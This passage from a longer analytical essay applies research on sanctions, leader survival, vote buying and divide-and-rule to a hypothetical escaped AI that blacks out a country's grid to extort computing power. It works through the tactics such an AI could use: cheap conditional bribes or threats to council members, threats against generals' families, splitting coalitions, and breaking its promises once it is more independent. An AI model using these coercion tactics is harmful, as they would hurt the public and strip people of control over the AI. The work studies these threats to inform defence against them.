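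Oechslin's evidence comes mainly from Haiti between 1991 and 1994 and Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Haiti's military rulers at times impounded medicine and humanitarian fuel, and they stopped technicians from helping farmers. Saddam Hussein's government imposed its own embargo on about 3.1 million people in northern Iraq, on top of the international one. In 1991 the UN Security Council authorised Iraq to sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, but the government did not take up the offer until 1996. Many middle-class Iraqis worked two or three jobs to feed their families, which left them little time to organise opposition. Both regimes were removed by American-led military operations rather than popular revolts.

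Oechslin calls this evidence anecdotal. Corrupt or vindictive rulers might have behaved the same way without planning to prevent revolt, and the 1991 Gulf War had already damaged Iraq's infrastructure. People were too tired to protest, but that is weak evidence that their rulers intended it. Still, the model shows a danger in treating public suffering as pressure on a government. In a blackout, a regime could leave hostile districts dark after engineers had restored enough power to reconnect them, or supply fuel only to people who did not protest. The tenants would then suffer more, and the president would be less likely to lose office.

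If an AI wanted computing power, the elite could end the pressure by handing over the machines. It would not need to flee, as it would if a government wanted regime change, so it would have less reason to starve the public to gain time. But an AI with no concern for the citizens might keep the power off long after Oechslin's sanctioning governments would have given up.

### Leaders with nowhere to go

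Conceding can harm a leader far more than any supporter, because some leaders who lose office also lose their freedom or their lives. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, compared leaders who left office by the normal rules with leaders forced out irregularly, for example by a coup. About 8 percent of the first group suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of the second. A leader who fears a coup therefore has reason to worry about much more than losing office. The figures don't show that the manner of removal caused the punishment, because brutal leaders may be more likely to be both overthrown and punished.

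Such a leader may keep fighting with little hope of winning. Suppose a president has a 5 percent chance of defeating the AI and would lose 1,000 by conceding, because angry officers would probably kill him. In the earlier inequality, *P* × *c* is then 50, so he holds out if he would lose only 5 from the rest of the blackout. A tenant who would lose 20 from the concession and 30 from the rest of the blackout would concede at once, because 5 percent of 20 is only 1.

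Goemans (2000) found a pattern of this kind in wars in *Fighting for Survival*, but the leaders who fought on were those of mixed regimes, which fall between democracy and dictatorship, rather than the most autocratic. These leaders were likely to lose power and suffer further punishment whether they lost a war moderately or disastrously, so they had little reason to accept a moderate defeat. They preferred to fight on, which Goemans calls a "gamble for resurrection". Wars that such regimes were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. Goemans also argues that German and Russian leaders kept fighting in the First World War after realising they were losing, because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards.

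Dictators and democratic leaders were more willing to cut their losses. According to a publisher's summary of a book by Goemans on the same subject, democratic leaders leave losing wars to appease the public, and autocrats do so to keep internal enemies from overthrowing them. This complicates the idea that the best-protected governments hold out longest. A dictator with a small, loyal coalition may find a blackout easy to bear, but may also survive a humiliating concession. Protection can lower both *b* and *c*, and whether it makes a leader hold out longer depends on which falls further.

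A blackout can itself lead to a coup, so fear of punishment can push a leader towards conceding. The effect of this fear depends on whether conceding or holding out seems more likely to cause a coup. Goemans argues that defeat in war makes coups more attractive to officers who expect to lose their careers, or who want to overturn a peace treaty. By the same logic, the generals hunting for the AI might overthrow a president who ordered them to stop, but they might also overthrow one who held out and let their own families freeze.

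A leader's responsibility for the crisis could also matter. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok (2013) argues that leaders whom people blame for a war are more likely to be punished if it goes badly, which gives them a reason to prolong it. A president who had championed the escaped AI might be more reluctant to concede than a successor who could blame the previous government.

If punishment makes leaders hold out, a safe exit should make them more flexible. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans, 2010) reaches this conclusion with a formal model, in which leaders concede more readily when the outcome has less effect on their hold on power and when losing office has milder consequences. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin, who fled Uganda in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia, with Muammar Gaddafi, who fought to the death in Libya in 2011 although several states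 had offered him sanctuary. Fallen rulers once retired abroad quite routinely, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018) recounts, but some recent ones have clung to power. Gaddafi's case suggests that an offer of safety may not be enough, since a leader also has to believe that the host country will keep its promise for years.

### When a stubborn leader helps the public

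Holding out longer than the public wants may still be good for the public. Schelling pointed out that people can strengthen their bargaining position by handing the decision to an agent with different incentives. An agent who cares less about the immediate pain is harder to coerce, and a coercer who knows this may not try.

In the break-even example, suppose the AI can keep the power off for ten weeks before engineers find it. Society would concede immediately, because it would lose 400 by conceding and 1,000 from ten weeks of blackout. The coalition would refuse, because its limit is 60 weeks. If the AI knew that, it would gain nothing by starting the blackout, and the public would lose nothing.

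If the AI attacks anyway, the public loses 1,000 instead of 400. A stubborn government therefore leaves the public better off only if its reputation prevents more than 60 percent of the attacks that a softer government would face. This threshold is lower if concessions invite further demands. The public would lose 1,200 by conceding three times, which is more than it would lose in one ten-week blackout, provided that the blackout ends the coercion.

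Jackson and Morelli formalize the argument. When countries can pay each other to avoid war, a perfectly representative citizen may want a leader more warlike than the citizen. In the example above, where an unbiased leader prefers peace, a leader with a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 from an unbiased neighbour and no war occurs. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In this version, a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased towards war, but war sometimes breaks out after a long delay.

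The strategy fails badly when both sides choose it. Two leaders with a bias of 3 go to war, and each country expects to lose 10. It can also fail when citizens choose a leader before they know how much will be at stake. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a bias of 3 secures a payment if the winner of a war would take 40 percent of the loser's wealth, but leads to war if the winner would take 60 percent. A more moderate leader would have avoided war in both cases, but would sometimes have secured a smaller payment. A government with a reputation for never giving in might likewise deter ordinary extortionists but fail to deter an AI that had far more to gain.

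Deterrence also requires the coercer to know what kind of leadership it faces. An escaped AI might misjudge the cabinet, or might want the blackout whether or not the government concedes, because it slows the search for the AI. A reputation for holding out would not help much in either case. It would help even less if the AI needed only one large concession and had no reason to care how the government would respond to the next demand.

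A more basic problem with relying on protected leaders to be stubborn is that their stubbornness protects the public only from demands that also threaten the leaders. Facing the same ten-week blackout, the coalition in the example would refuse to give up something worth 60 to it but would give up something worth 2 at once, even if both concessions harmed the public equally. A coercer that understood this would ask for the citizens' medical records and leave the president's powers alone. It might do still better with offers to individual members of the coalition, but that is a separate problem.

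Some concessions also make the next threat worse. Jackson and Morelli show that a large payment can cause a war that a smaller one would have prevented. In their example, two countries each have 100, and one threatens to attack. A payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from a half to three-quarters, so it takes the money and attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and prevents the attack. Giving the AI computing power could have the same effect as the larger payment, because it would help the AI carry out another attack. Half a data centre might be a safer concession than a whole one, but only if the government could tell roughly how much computing power would make the AI dangerous.

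### If leaders come to need their people less

In all of these models, people matter to leaders partly because leaders need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automation could weaken this dependence. States now rely on citizens for taxes, labour and military service, and even dictators need people to staff their security forces, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. If AI systems did most of the work and policing, a government would have less reason to keep the population healthy, educated or content.

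Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its people has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. In selectorate theory's terms, automation could reduce the number of supporters a leader needs. It could also reduce the leader's risk of losing office to public anger, because surveillance systems might detect a protest before it began and machines would carry out an order to break it up. The table's 12-week break-even time, which came from the risk of unrest, would then move back towards 60 weeks.

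This is an argument about a long-term trend, and Kulveit and colleagues do not test it on governments under coercion. Automation would also give leaders new reasons to fear a blackout. Police drones need charging, and the data centres behind them use a lot of electricity. A government that had replaced most of its soldiers and tax officials with machines could lose its revenue and its security forces when the grid failed, even if the palace had plenty of diesel. An AI that could break into computer systems would also have many more of them to attack. The weekly cost of a blackout to the coalition could then be much higher than 1, and the coalition might want to concede sooner than its counterparts do today.

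## Models of dividing a coalition with targeted threats and offers

A coercer can direct threats and offers at particular members of a coalition instead of putting equal pressure on everyone. The number of members it has to win over depends on how the group makes decisions. Under some conditions a coercer could win a vote while giving up almost nothing, but a few changes to the rules would force it to give up a great deal to win the same vote.

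### Buying five votes for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes get a committee to approve something every member opposes. A 2004 version of the article gives the example of a developer who wants three neighbours to sell her a shared green on terrible terms. The same reasoning applies to a five-member emergency council in the blackout.

Suppose the five-member council will vote on whether to give the AI computing power, and three yes votes are enough to approve the proposal. Each member would lose 100 if it passed, so all five plan to vote no. The AI then privately offers each member 1 for voting yes, plus another 100 if that vote is decisive. A yes vote is decisive when exactly two other members also vote yes, because the proposal would fail without it.

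| Other members voting yes | Member's result from voting no | Member's result from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 (concession fails) | 1 (concession fails) |
| 2 | 0 (concession fails) | −100 + 101 = 1 (concession passes) |
| 3 or 4 | −100 (concession passes) | −100 + 1 = −99 (concession passes) |

Voting yes leaves a member better off by 1 in every row, so no member needs to guess how the others will vote, and all five vote yes. With five yes votes, no single vote is decisive, so the AI owes only 5, while the members together lose 500.

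A single official with the power to decide would have wanted at least 100. The AI can win over the council with less because no member can prevent the concession alone. In most cases, a member who refuses gives up 1 and changes nothing. In the one case where refusing would prevent a loss, the AI has promised to make up that loss.

The AI could leave out the member most likely to report it. Offers to the other four would produce four yes votes at a total cost of 4, and the concession would still pass if one of them changed sides.

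Dal Bó's model includes only payments, but threats can have the same effect. Suppose the AI threatens each member with a loss of 1 for voting no, perhaps a few extra hours without power in the member's home town, or 101 if that vote is decisive. Voting yes is again better by 1 whatever the others do, so everyone votes yes and the AI doesn't have to carry out any of its threats.

The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa may have done something similar when he tampered with a jury. According to *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a witness's testimony suggests that Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. People who think their vote is unlikely to matter will sell it for less.

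### Rules that raise the price

The scheme works only if the AI can see how each member voted, members believe its offers, and they have no binding agreement with one another. The table shows how the price changes when the council's rules or the AI's options change.

| Conditions | Least the AI must pay |
|---|---|
| Open votes, with extra pay for a decisive vote | 4 |
| Open votes, with only a flat payment for voting yes | just over 300 |
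| Secret votes, with only the decision made public | just over 300 |
| Open votes, and public anger costs each yes voter a further 80 | just over 320 |
| Conceding requires all five votes | just over 500 |

With a secret ballot, the AI can't tell who cast a decisive vote. It can still promise to pay members if the council concedes, but it must then compensate three of them in full. The vote count must also stay secret, because an outsider who saw only the totals could in theory get a unanimous yes from a committee of more than three for almost no money, as Dal Bó showed in an earlier draft. That scheme is fragile, since it requires members to know one another's offers and fails if some of them vote unpredictably.

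Open voting protects the council better than secrecy if the public punishes members who concede. With these numbers, the harm to each member from public anger over a yes vote must exceed 75, because the AI has to compensate four members for it. This assumes that a secret ballot would remove that harm. Dal Bó uses this kind of reasoning to explain why legislators often vote publicly while citizens vote in secret. In a blackout, open voting could make the AI's job easier if the tenants want to concede, because their anger would then fall on the members who vote no.

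Members also have to believe that the AI could pay 101 to each of three people, although it never expects to. Dal Bó's earlier draft considers three voters who all know one another's offers and ignore any set of offers that adds up to more than the outsider would gain. The outsider can still win for almost nothing if its gain is large enough to compensate two of them. It may therefore avoid paying for a majority by showing that it could afford one.

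Promising one another to vote no doesn't protect the members, because each would still do better by voting yes. If they made a binding agreement in advance that anyone who voted yes had to pay those who voted no, they could raise the price the AI must pay as high as they liked. They would need enough money for the penalty to deter them and someone to enforce it. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties can fill this role in a legislature.

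A unanimity rule makes every vote decisive, so the AI has to compensate everyone. The council could adopt the rule after hearing the offers, by a secret vote on procedure. If changing the rule takes all five votes, the AI can block the change by fully compensating one member, for about 100. If any member can insist on unanimity, the AI can't profitably buy a concession that is worth less to it than the 500 the council would lose. But unanimity also lets one member who is shielded from the blackout, such as a general with a good generator, make the whole country hold out.

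Many concessions don't depend on a vote. In the opening scenario, the AI needs both the president's agreement and the data centre chief executive's cooperation, so each is decisive and can ask for full compensation. Dal Bó's scheme is more dangerous where people are interchangeable, for instance if any three of five officers could call off the search for the AI.

### Punishing the first to resist

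The economists Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier (2004) describe a related strategy in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*. In their model, a ruler who robs everyone can survive even though his subjects could remove him by acting together. He threatens to impose ruinous taxes on anyone who proposes his removal, and promises the money to the people whose support the proposer would need.

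Suppose a ruler takes 40 a year from the army and 40 from the engineers. If both groups turned on him, each would get its 40 back. But if the army proposed this, he would raise its tax to 90 and give the extra 50 to the engineers. They would gain 50 by staying loyal and only 40 by joining the revolt, so they would stay loyal. The army expects this and never makes the proposal, so the ruler keeps taking 40 from each group and never pays the 50.

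Acemoglu and his co-authors expect this method to work better when the ruler has foreign aid or oil revenue to pay people with, and when the groups that might oppose him care little about the future. After a first concession, an AI could use it to keep a cabinet from changing its mind. The AI could threaten to black out the district of the first minister who proposed resuming the search, and promise that district's electricity to the other ministers' districts. It would have to find out who spoke first, so secrecy inside the cabinet would again be valuable.

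### Pressure on a ruler's allies

Governments already pressure selected members of foreign regimes by freezing their assets and banning them from travelling. *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (Wong, Grauvogel and Marinov, 2026) models what happens when the ruler sees this pressure and reacts before his allies do.

The ruler first decides how much power to give the elite, on a scale from 0 to 1. He needs the elite to put down popular uprisings, but a powerful elite can also overthrow him. The elite then serves him, walks away or attempts a coup. Some elites are loyal and always serve, while others are opportunists who choose whichever option benefits them most, and the ruler doesn't know which kind he has. Sanctions reduce the elite's payoff by *s*, but only while it serves the regime.

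In one of Wong and colleagues' illustrations, an opportunistic elite with power *x* compares these payoffs:

- serving: (0.4 + 0.5*x*) × (1 − *s*)
- a coup: 1.5*x*
- walking away: 0.2

The first bracket is the regime's chance of surviving an uprising with the elite's help. Without that help, the chance is 0.4. A coup succeeds with probability *x*, and a successful coup is worth 1.5. Without sanctions, opportunists serve as long as *x* is no more than 0.4, so a cautious ruler lets *x* go no higher. If *s* is 0.4, the limit falls to 0.2. If *s* is above about 0.57, no amount of power will persuade them to serve.

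Under sanctions, the ruler can therefore either take power away from the elite, which prevents a coup but weakens him against an uprising, or give the elite everything and hope it is loyal. The table shows the better choice for a ruler who thinks the elite is 30 percent likely to be loyal and for one who thinks it is 60 percent likely.

| Cost of sanctions (*s*) | Ruler who distrusts the elite (30% likely to be loyal) | Ruler who trusts the elite (60% likely to be loyal) |
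|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives 0.4; 40% risk of falling to an uprising, no coup | Gives 0.4; 40% risk of falling to an uprising, no coup |
| 0.4 | Gives 0.2; 50% risk of falling to an uprising, no coup | Gives 1; 6% risk from an uprising, 40% from a coup |
| 0.6 | Gives 0.13 and opportunists leave; 58% risk from an uprising | Gives 1; 6% risk from an uprising, 40% from a coup |

The distrustful ruler ends up with a weaker security force and is easier for the public to remove, which Wong and colleagues describe as liberalisation. The trusting ruler's subjects face harsher repression than before, and his main danger becomes a coup. Sanctions make both rulers less likely to survive, but a coercer that misjudges the elite's loyalty could cause a coup when it wanted an uprising.

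The two examples are Eritrea and Venezuela. Eritrea was under UN sanctions on individuals from 2009 to 2018, and mostly loyal veterans of its liberation war held the senior posts. One expert interviewed by Wong and colleagues said the regime let blacklisted people smuggle goods to keep them loyal. The government faced no serious challenge from the public, but high-ranking generals backed a failed coup attempt in 2013. In Venezuela, where American sanctions on individuals began in 2014, President Nicolás Maduro distrusted his elite. He often reshuffled military leaders and kept parallel security forces. Several prominent figures defected, including Hugo Carvajal, who had run military intelligence for ten years. Large protests took place in 2019 and 2024.

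The researchers chose these countries because each fits one side of the model, and they acknowledge that sanctions were only one of several influences. Venezuela also had several coup attempts, though under the model we would expect these more in a country like Eritrea. The main model does not let the ruler concede. In an extension that does, he is unlikely to concede when his regime is strong and his elite is loyal.

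Still, the ruler's reaction to threats against individuals could lower the government's chance of successful resistance (*P*) in a blackout, even if nobody defects. Suppose an AI threatened the families of three generals, and the president responded by taking away their troops. The generals might have stayed loyal, but fewer soldiers would be hunting for the AI and guarding the grid.

### Pressuring leaders and citizens at once

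A blackout hurts the public as well as any officials it reaches, so it resembles a trade embargo more than an asset freeze. In *A principal, multi-agent model of sanctions*, Baliga (2022) compares comprehensive sanctions, which hurt citizens so that their unrest will push the government to change course or bring it down, with targeted sanctions, which hurt the elite directly.

Neither the elite nor the citizens know whether the coercer would be content once they comply or is what Baliga calls an imperialist, who would use their cooperation to demand more. Baliga concludes that the coercer must define clearly what it wants, commit to lifting the sanctions when it gets that, and convince people that its aims are limited. Otherwise citizens may support their government more because an outsider is attacking the country, which political scientists call a rally effect.

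The two kinds of pressure can also interfere with each other. Suppose citizens think there is a 50 percent chance that the coercer is an imperialist. Their leaders know whether it is, and would never concede to an imperialist. Under mild personal pressure, the leaders would concede to a coercer with limited aims 20 percent of the time, so if they refuse, the citizens' estimate rises only to 56 percent. Under severe pressure, the leaders would concede to such a coercer 80 percent of the time, so a refusal raises the estimate to 83 percent. The citizens then have more reason to fear giving in and less reason to revolt.

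Baliga therefore recommends heavy comprehensive sanctions only against near-democracies, and only when people are fairly sure the coercer's aims are limited. The example is South Africa, where white voters could pressure politicians and had little reason to expect foreign domination after apartheid. Decades of comprehensive sanctions on Iran, Cuba and North Korea achieved much less. Baliga prefers targeted sanctions against autocracies, because the state can suppress unrest.

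Baliga's model treats the elite as a single agent, so it can't show a ruler's allies turning on him. Wong and colleagues model the ruler and his allies separately, which seems closer to how governments use blacklists. By their count, the head of state or government was on an American or EU blacklist in only slightly more than 10 percent of the countries under sanctions in 2021.

An escaped AI would struggle to meet Baliga's conditions because people would have little reason to trust it. If the president refused to concede while his own house was dark, people would grow more suspicious of the AI, and the blackout might unite the country behind him.

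### Uniting against an AI

People who agree that an AI is dangerous may still fail to act together. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, Park and Tegmark (2023) model a struggle between a movement that wants AI to assist human workers and one that wants it to replace them. The opponents are companies and people, but the same mathematics would apply to an AI system.

One side has *m* parts and the other has *n*, and they fight a series of battles, each between one part from either side. Each victory gains one position, and a side loses when it has no positions left. If the second side is *s* times as strong overall, the first side's chance of winning the whole conflict is

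(1 − ρ*ᵐ*) / (1 − ρ*ᵐ*⁺*ⁿ*), where ρ = *sm*/*n*.

When ρ is 1, the chance is *m*/(*m* + *n*). A united side wins 33 percent of the time against a united opponent twice as strong. It wins 24 percent of the time if it is split into two parts, and 10 percent if it is split into five. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best whenever the opponent is strong enough. Some division can be harmless or even useful against a weak and divided opponent.

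Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the value of winning, multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, is greater than that sacrifice. In the example, going from two parts to one raises the chance by 9.5 percentage points. A member who values victory at 1,000 would give up as much as 95 for unity, while one who thinks the danger will mostly fall on others, and so values victory at 200, would give up only 19. Members may also refuse because they care little about the future, or because they expect to gain if the other side wins. Members who think either defeat or victory is certain won't give up anything for unity.

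This gives a coercer several ways to keep a coalition apart. An AI could tell the generals that it had no quarrel with the army, or tell ministers that the search was hopeless. It would have to persuade only one of them, because staying united needs everyone's consent. Unanimity protected the members of Dal Bó's council. It would also protect a government that needed everyone's consent to concede, rather than to keep resisting, because the AI would then have to win over all of them.

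Park and Tegmark support their model with examples such as Napoleon's first Italian campaign, in which 38,000 French troops separated and beat 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrian troops. These battles illustrate the model but don't test it, because a test would also have to include coalitions that stayed united and lost. The model also gives every part of a side the same force, whereas members of a real government differ in strength.

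### Which people an AI would still need

If an AI depends on people, some of them will be in a better position to bargain than others. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and an AI dividing a fixed amount of resources. The AI's independence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how productive it would be without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most a share equal to 1 minus its independence. In one illustration, people need a third of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. Trade with such an AI can't give them that much once its independence passes two-thirds.

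Mohseni then separates people into groups. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would with no deal, even if the AI can't do without what they supply. To get more, a group has to control something the AI can't get elsewhere. In the blackout, a chief executive who ran the only suitable data centre could demand a lot from the AI. If there were three such data centres, each chief executive would know that a rival might accept less, much as Dal Bó's council members knew that the others might vote yes.

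In a numerical example, an elite of 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. "Care" is the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete concern). The table shows how much care each group needs from the AI to stay at least as well off as it was before AI.

| | Elite | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining power (the AI has 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Share of earlier welfare lost if bargaining fails | 20% | 80% |
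| Care needed when the AI's independence is 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Care needed when the AI's independence is 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

Until independence passes 0.92, the elite does well even if the AI cares nothing for it. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them a great deal, starting at a much lower level of independence.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the assumptions. When Mohseni gave everyone else the elite's bargaining power and conflict cost, they no longer needed any care from the AI at an independence of 0.5. Mohseni gives ordinary people less bargaining power because they can replace one another, but the numbers are invented. The numbers also describe a long-term division of resources, while a blackout might last only a few weeks.

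The differences in losses from conflict do resemble the difference between a president with a generator and a tenant without one. People who lose less when talks fail can hold out for better terms, but those terms may benefit only them. An elite that controlled the chips could make a separate deal with the AI that the tenants would have to live with. Mohseni points out that the tenants' welfare would then depend on how much the elite cared about them.

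### Whether an AI would keep its promises

An offer to a general or a minister works only if the recipient believes it. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps its word, giving the example of a large company that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for paying. An AI would have the same reason to keep its word only while it expected to need people's help again.

Suppose the AI promises an official 100 for helping it take over a data centre, and each further year of that official's help is worth 20 to it. If it weights each year at 0.9 of the year before, all future help is worth 180 to it now, so it would pay to keep that help. But once it has the data centre, it can do most of the official's work itself. A year of help is then worth 5 and all future help 45, so the AI does better by keeping the 100.

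Mohseni finds the same difficulty when people can halt the development of an AI that is becoming more powerful and independent. Both sides might gain by continuing, but the AI will be able to demand better terms later, so people who foresee this will halt development now. If the AI could bind itself to future terms, people would never halt development that could benefit both sides. The commitment would have to hold even if the AI became clever enough to try to escape it, so Mohseni argues for setting up such commitments while people still have leverage.

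A moderately friendly AI might still have trouble getting people to trust its promises. Mohseni tested a range of assumptions about the AI's later independence and bargaining power. When the AI cared nothing for people, humans halted development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of cases. When its care was set at 0.8, the share rose to 86 percent, because the AI was already giving people a better deal and they had more to lose. The share fell to zero only once care passed about 0.995. These figures are shares of the assumed cases, not probabilities.

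An official could ask for payment in advance, or the two sides could trade in small steps, such as a few servers for each district the AI reconnected. Small steps limit what either side can lose by being cheated once. But the AI would still grow stronger with each batch of servers, and it would have little reason to honour the last step.

The most tempting offers may be the hardest to believe. If the AI promised to make a general president, he would have to trust it for years, and, like a defector in selectorate theory, he would have no assurance of a lasting place. Money paid today requires much less trust. Threats can stay believable after promises no longer are, because an AI that could cut the power once without anyone's help could probably do it again.

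## Statistical studies of economic sanctions

Economic sanctions provide the largest record of outsiders hurting a population to change its government's behavior. A trade embargo, like a blackout, mostly hurts people who cannot end it by agreeing to the demand. Governments have imposed sanctions often enough for researchers to compare hundreds of cases and check some of the claims that the models only derive from assumptions.

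### How often sanctions work

In the best-known count, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of cases. Political Capital (2022), a Hungarian research institute, reports the figure for 174 cases and adds that modest goals were much easier to achieve than regime change. Pape, whose study of bombing reached a similarly bleak conclusion about punishment, reanalysed the data and argued that the true rate was closer to 5 percent. According to Scale Systems, a website that names no author, he rejected cases in which the outcome was due to military force or some other cause.

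Much of this dispute is about how to assign credit. If a government gives in while it is under an embargo and also expects an invasion, one researcher may record a success for sanctions and another a success for the military threat. It could be just as hard to tell why a president conceded after a blackout if the search for the AI had also collapsed.

The newest large collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, 2025). It classifies the outcome for each aim of a sanction as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or ongoing. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) breaks these outcomes down by aim. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement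 and 15 percent in failure. The other 40 percent were still in place.

The success rate for human rights sanctions is therefore 40 percent of all cases, but 67 percent of finished ones. Leaving out unfinished cases makes sanctions look more effective, because a target that has held out for thirty years is not counted. The scores are also based on public documents and announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions, which may prefer to describe a retreat as a success.

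Among sanctions with aims unrelated to security, those meant to change a specific policy failed most often. This category is probably the closest to the AI's demand for computing power and a promise. Attempts to destabilise a regime also failed more often than they succeeded or ended in a settlement.

### Which governments give in

If protected leaders hold out longer, sanctions should work better against leaders who depend on the support of more of the people who suffer. Lektzian and Souva (2007), in *An Institutional Theory of Sanctions Onset and Success*, use selectorate theory to make this argument. A leader who needs only a small coalition to stay in power can protect its members from most of the harm. Sanctions also create rents, or extra profits from scarcity, which an autocrat can pass to supporters. For instance, if an embargo makes petrol scarce, a general with an import licence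 may get richer.

Lektzian and Souva tested their argument on all sanctions by one country against another between 1948 and 1990. They used two outcome measures and a statistical method that accounts for governments choosing when to impose sanctions. They concluded that economically painful sanctions are less likely to succeed against a non-democracy than against a democracy.

A later analysis by José Caetano and colleagues (2023) points the same way. It used the Global Sanctions Data Base to study how sanctions end, separating cases where the target complied from cases where the sanctioning country gave up. Felbermayr and colleagues report that targets were more likely to comply if they were more democratic, more equal or more politically volatile. The result for equality fits the idea that leaders hold out when they are spared what others suffer, but does not show it, because equal countries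 differ from unequal ones in many other ways.

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner offers a rival explanation and contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. UN sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet Saddam Hussein kept all of Kuwait until an army drove him out. In 1991 the United States put far milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to secure a freeze on new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the election of June 1992. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze that August.

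Drezner explains Israel's concession by its alliance with the United States, though the case also looks like a clear example of accountability because voters replaced a leader who held out with one who conceded. Iraq, by contrast, was an American enemy. A country that expects more disputes with a coercer has reason to fear that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. Allies worry less about this and so concede more. Drezner also argues that sanctions looked weaker than they were because researchers had studied too many famous disputes between enemies and too few quiet ones between allies.

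An escaped AI would be an extreme case of an enemy, so the public and its leaders might both refuse to give it computing power for fear of what it would demand next. If so, a government's long resistance would be weak evidence that its leaders were ignoring the public.

Other researchers have studied whether sanctions threaten leaders, which *h*, the expected loss of office from holding out, is meant to capture. Nikolay Marinov (2005) found that sanctions made rulers less secure, especially democratic ones. Susan Hannah Allen (2008) linked sanctions to protest against the government, but doubted that hurting a whole population would change policy in an autocracy. People there may be just as angry but have fewer ways to act on it.

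Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright (2010) found that sanctions shortened the life of some types of authoritarian regime, depending partly on whether the ruler could still raise revenue. Losing oil money threatens a dictator who uses it to buy loyalty, but a working tax system can make up some of the loss.

Protest and a leader's loss of office are easily confused with concessions, but neither guarantees one. Protest may lead to a crackdown, and a leader who falls may be replaced by someone more stubborn. In Israel, the concession followed the loss of office within months, but a coup could just as well bring in officers determined to hold out.

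### Who dies under sanctions

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, The Lancet Global Health, 2025) is the largest study of sanctions and deaths. It covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021 and sanctions by the United States, the European Union and the UN.

Countries under sanctions are often in crisis already, so their death rates might have risen anyway. To account for this, Rodríguez and colleagues compared each country's death rates with and without sanctions, adjusting for worldwide trends and for factors such as income, war and democracy. They gave more weight to the unsanctioned cases that most resembled the sanctioned ones. They found no significant rise in deaths in the years just before sanctions began. They also ran a test using votes in the UN General Assembly, reasoning that disagreement with the US or EU on foreign policy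 makes a country more likely to be sanctioned but does not itself affect health.

Sanctions raised mortality among children under five by about 9 percent and among people aged 60 to 80 by about 2 percent. In a country where 40 of every 1,000 children die before the age of five, a 9 percent increase would mean between three and four more deaths per 1,000. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year.

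Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that sanctions imposed without the UN caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 367,838 to 760,677. That is 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. Over the whole period, children under five made up 51 percent of the deaths from sanctions, and people under 15 or between 60 and 80 made up 77 percent.

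Few of those people could go on strike, resign from a ministry or join a coup. Their deaths put pressure on a government mainly through relatives who can. The study has no separate figures for the families of ministers and generals, so it can't show directly that leaders escaped the harm, but it seems unlikely that many of their infants died from shortages of medicine.

The estimate is still observational, and factors the controls miss could account for part of it. The Center for Economic and Policy Research funded the work, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. American sanctions seemed to account for the result. UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect, although the data could not rule out a substantial one.

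Cutting off aid seems to do similar damage. Another study found that aid sanctions lasting at least five years can undo 64 percent of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal mortality and 29 percent of its progress in reducing infant mortality (Stanford University, 2025).

Matthias Neuenkirch and Florian Neumeier found in 2016 that sanctions increased poverty. Sanctions also have political effects, some of which help the government. Dursun Peksen and Reed Wood have each linked sanctions to more repression. Nicolás Idrobo (2024) connects them with waves of emigration by opposition supporters, which remove the people most likely to protest. An embargo on arms or military aid can instead weaken a regime's ability to repress. A power cut might hinder both repression and protest, since it could disable police cameras and stop protesters from charging their phones.

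### Whether it helps to aim at the elite

Governments responded to the suffering in Iraq and elsewhere by moving towards targeted sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues calculate that by 2023, about 80 percent of sanctions between pairs of countries did not restrict trade. If broad sanctions fail because leaders are sheltered from them, sanctions that reach those leaders should work better. Risa Brooks made a version of this argument in 2002.

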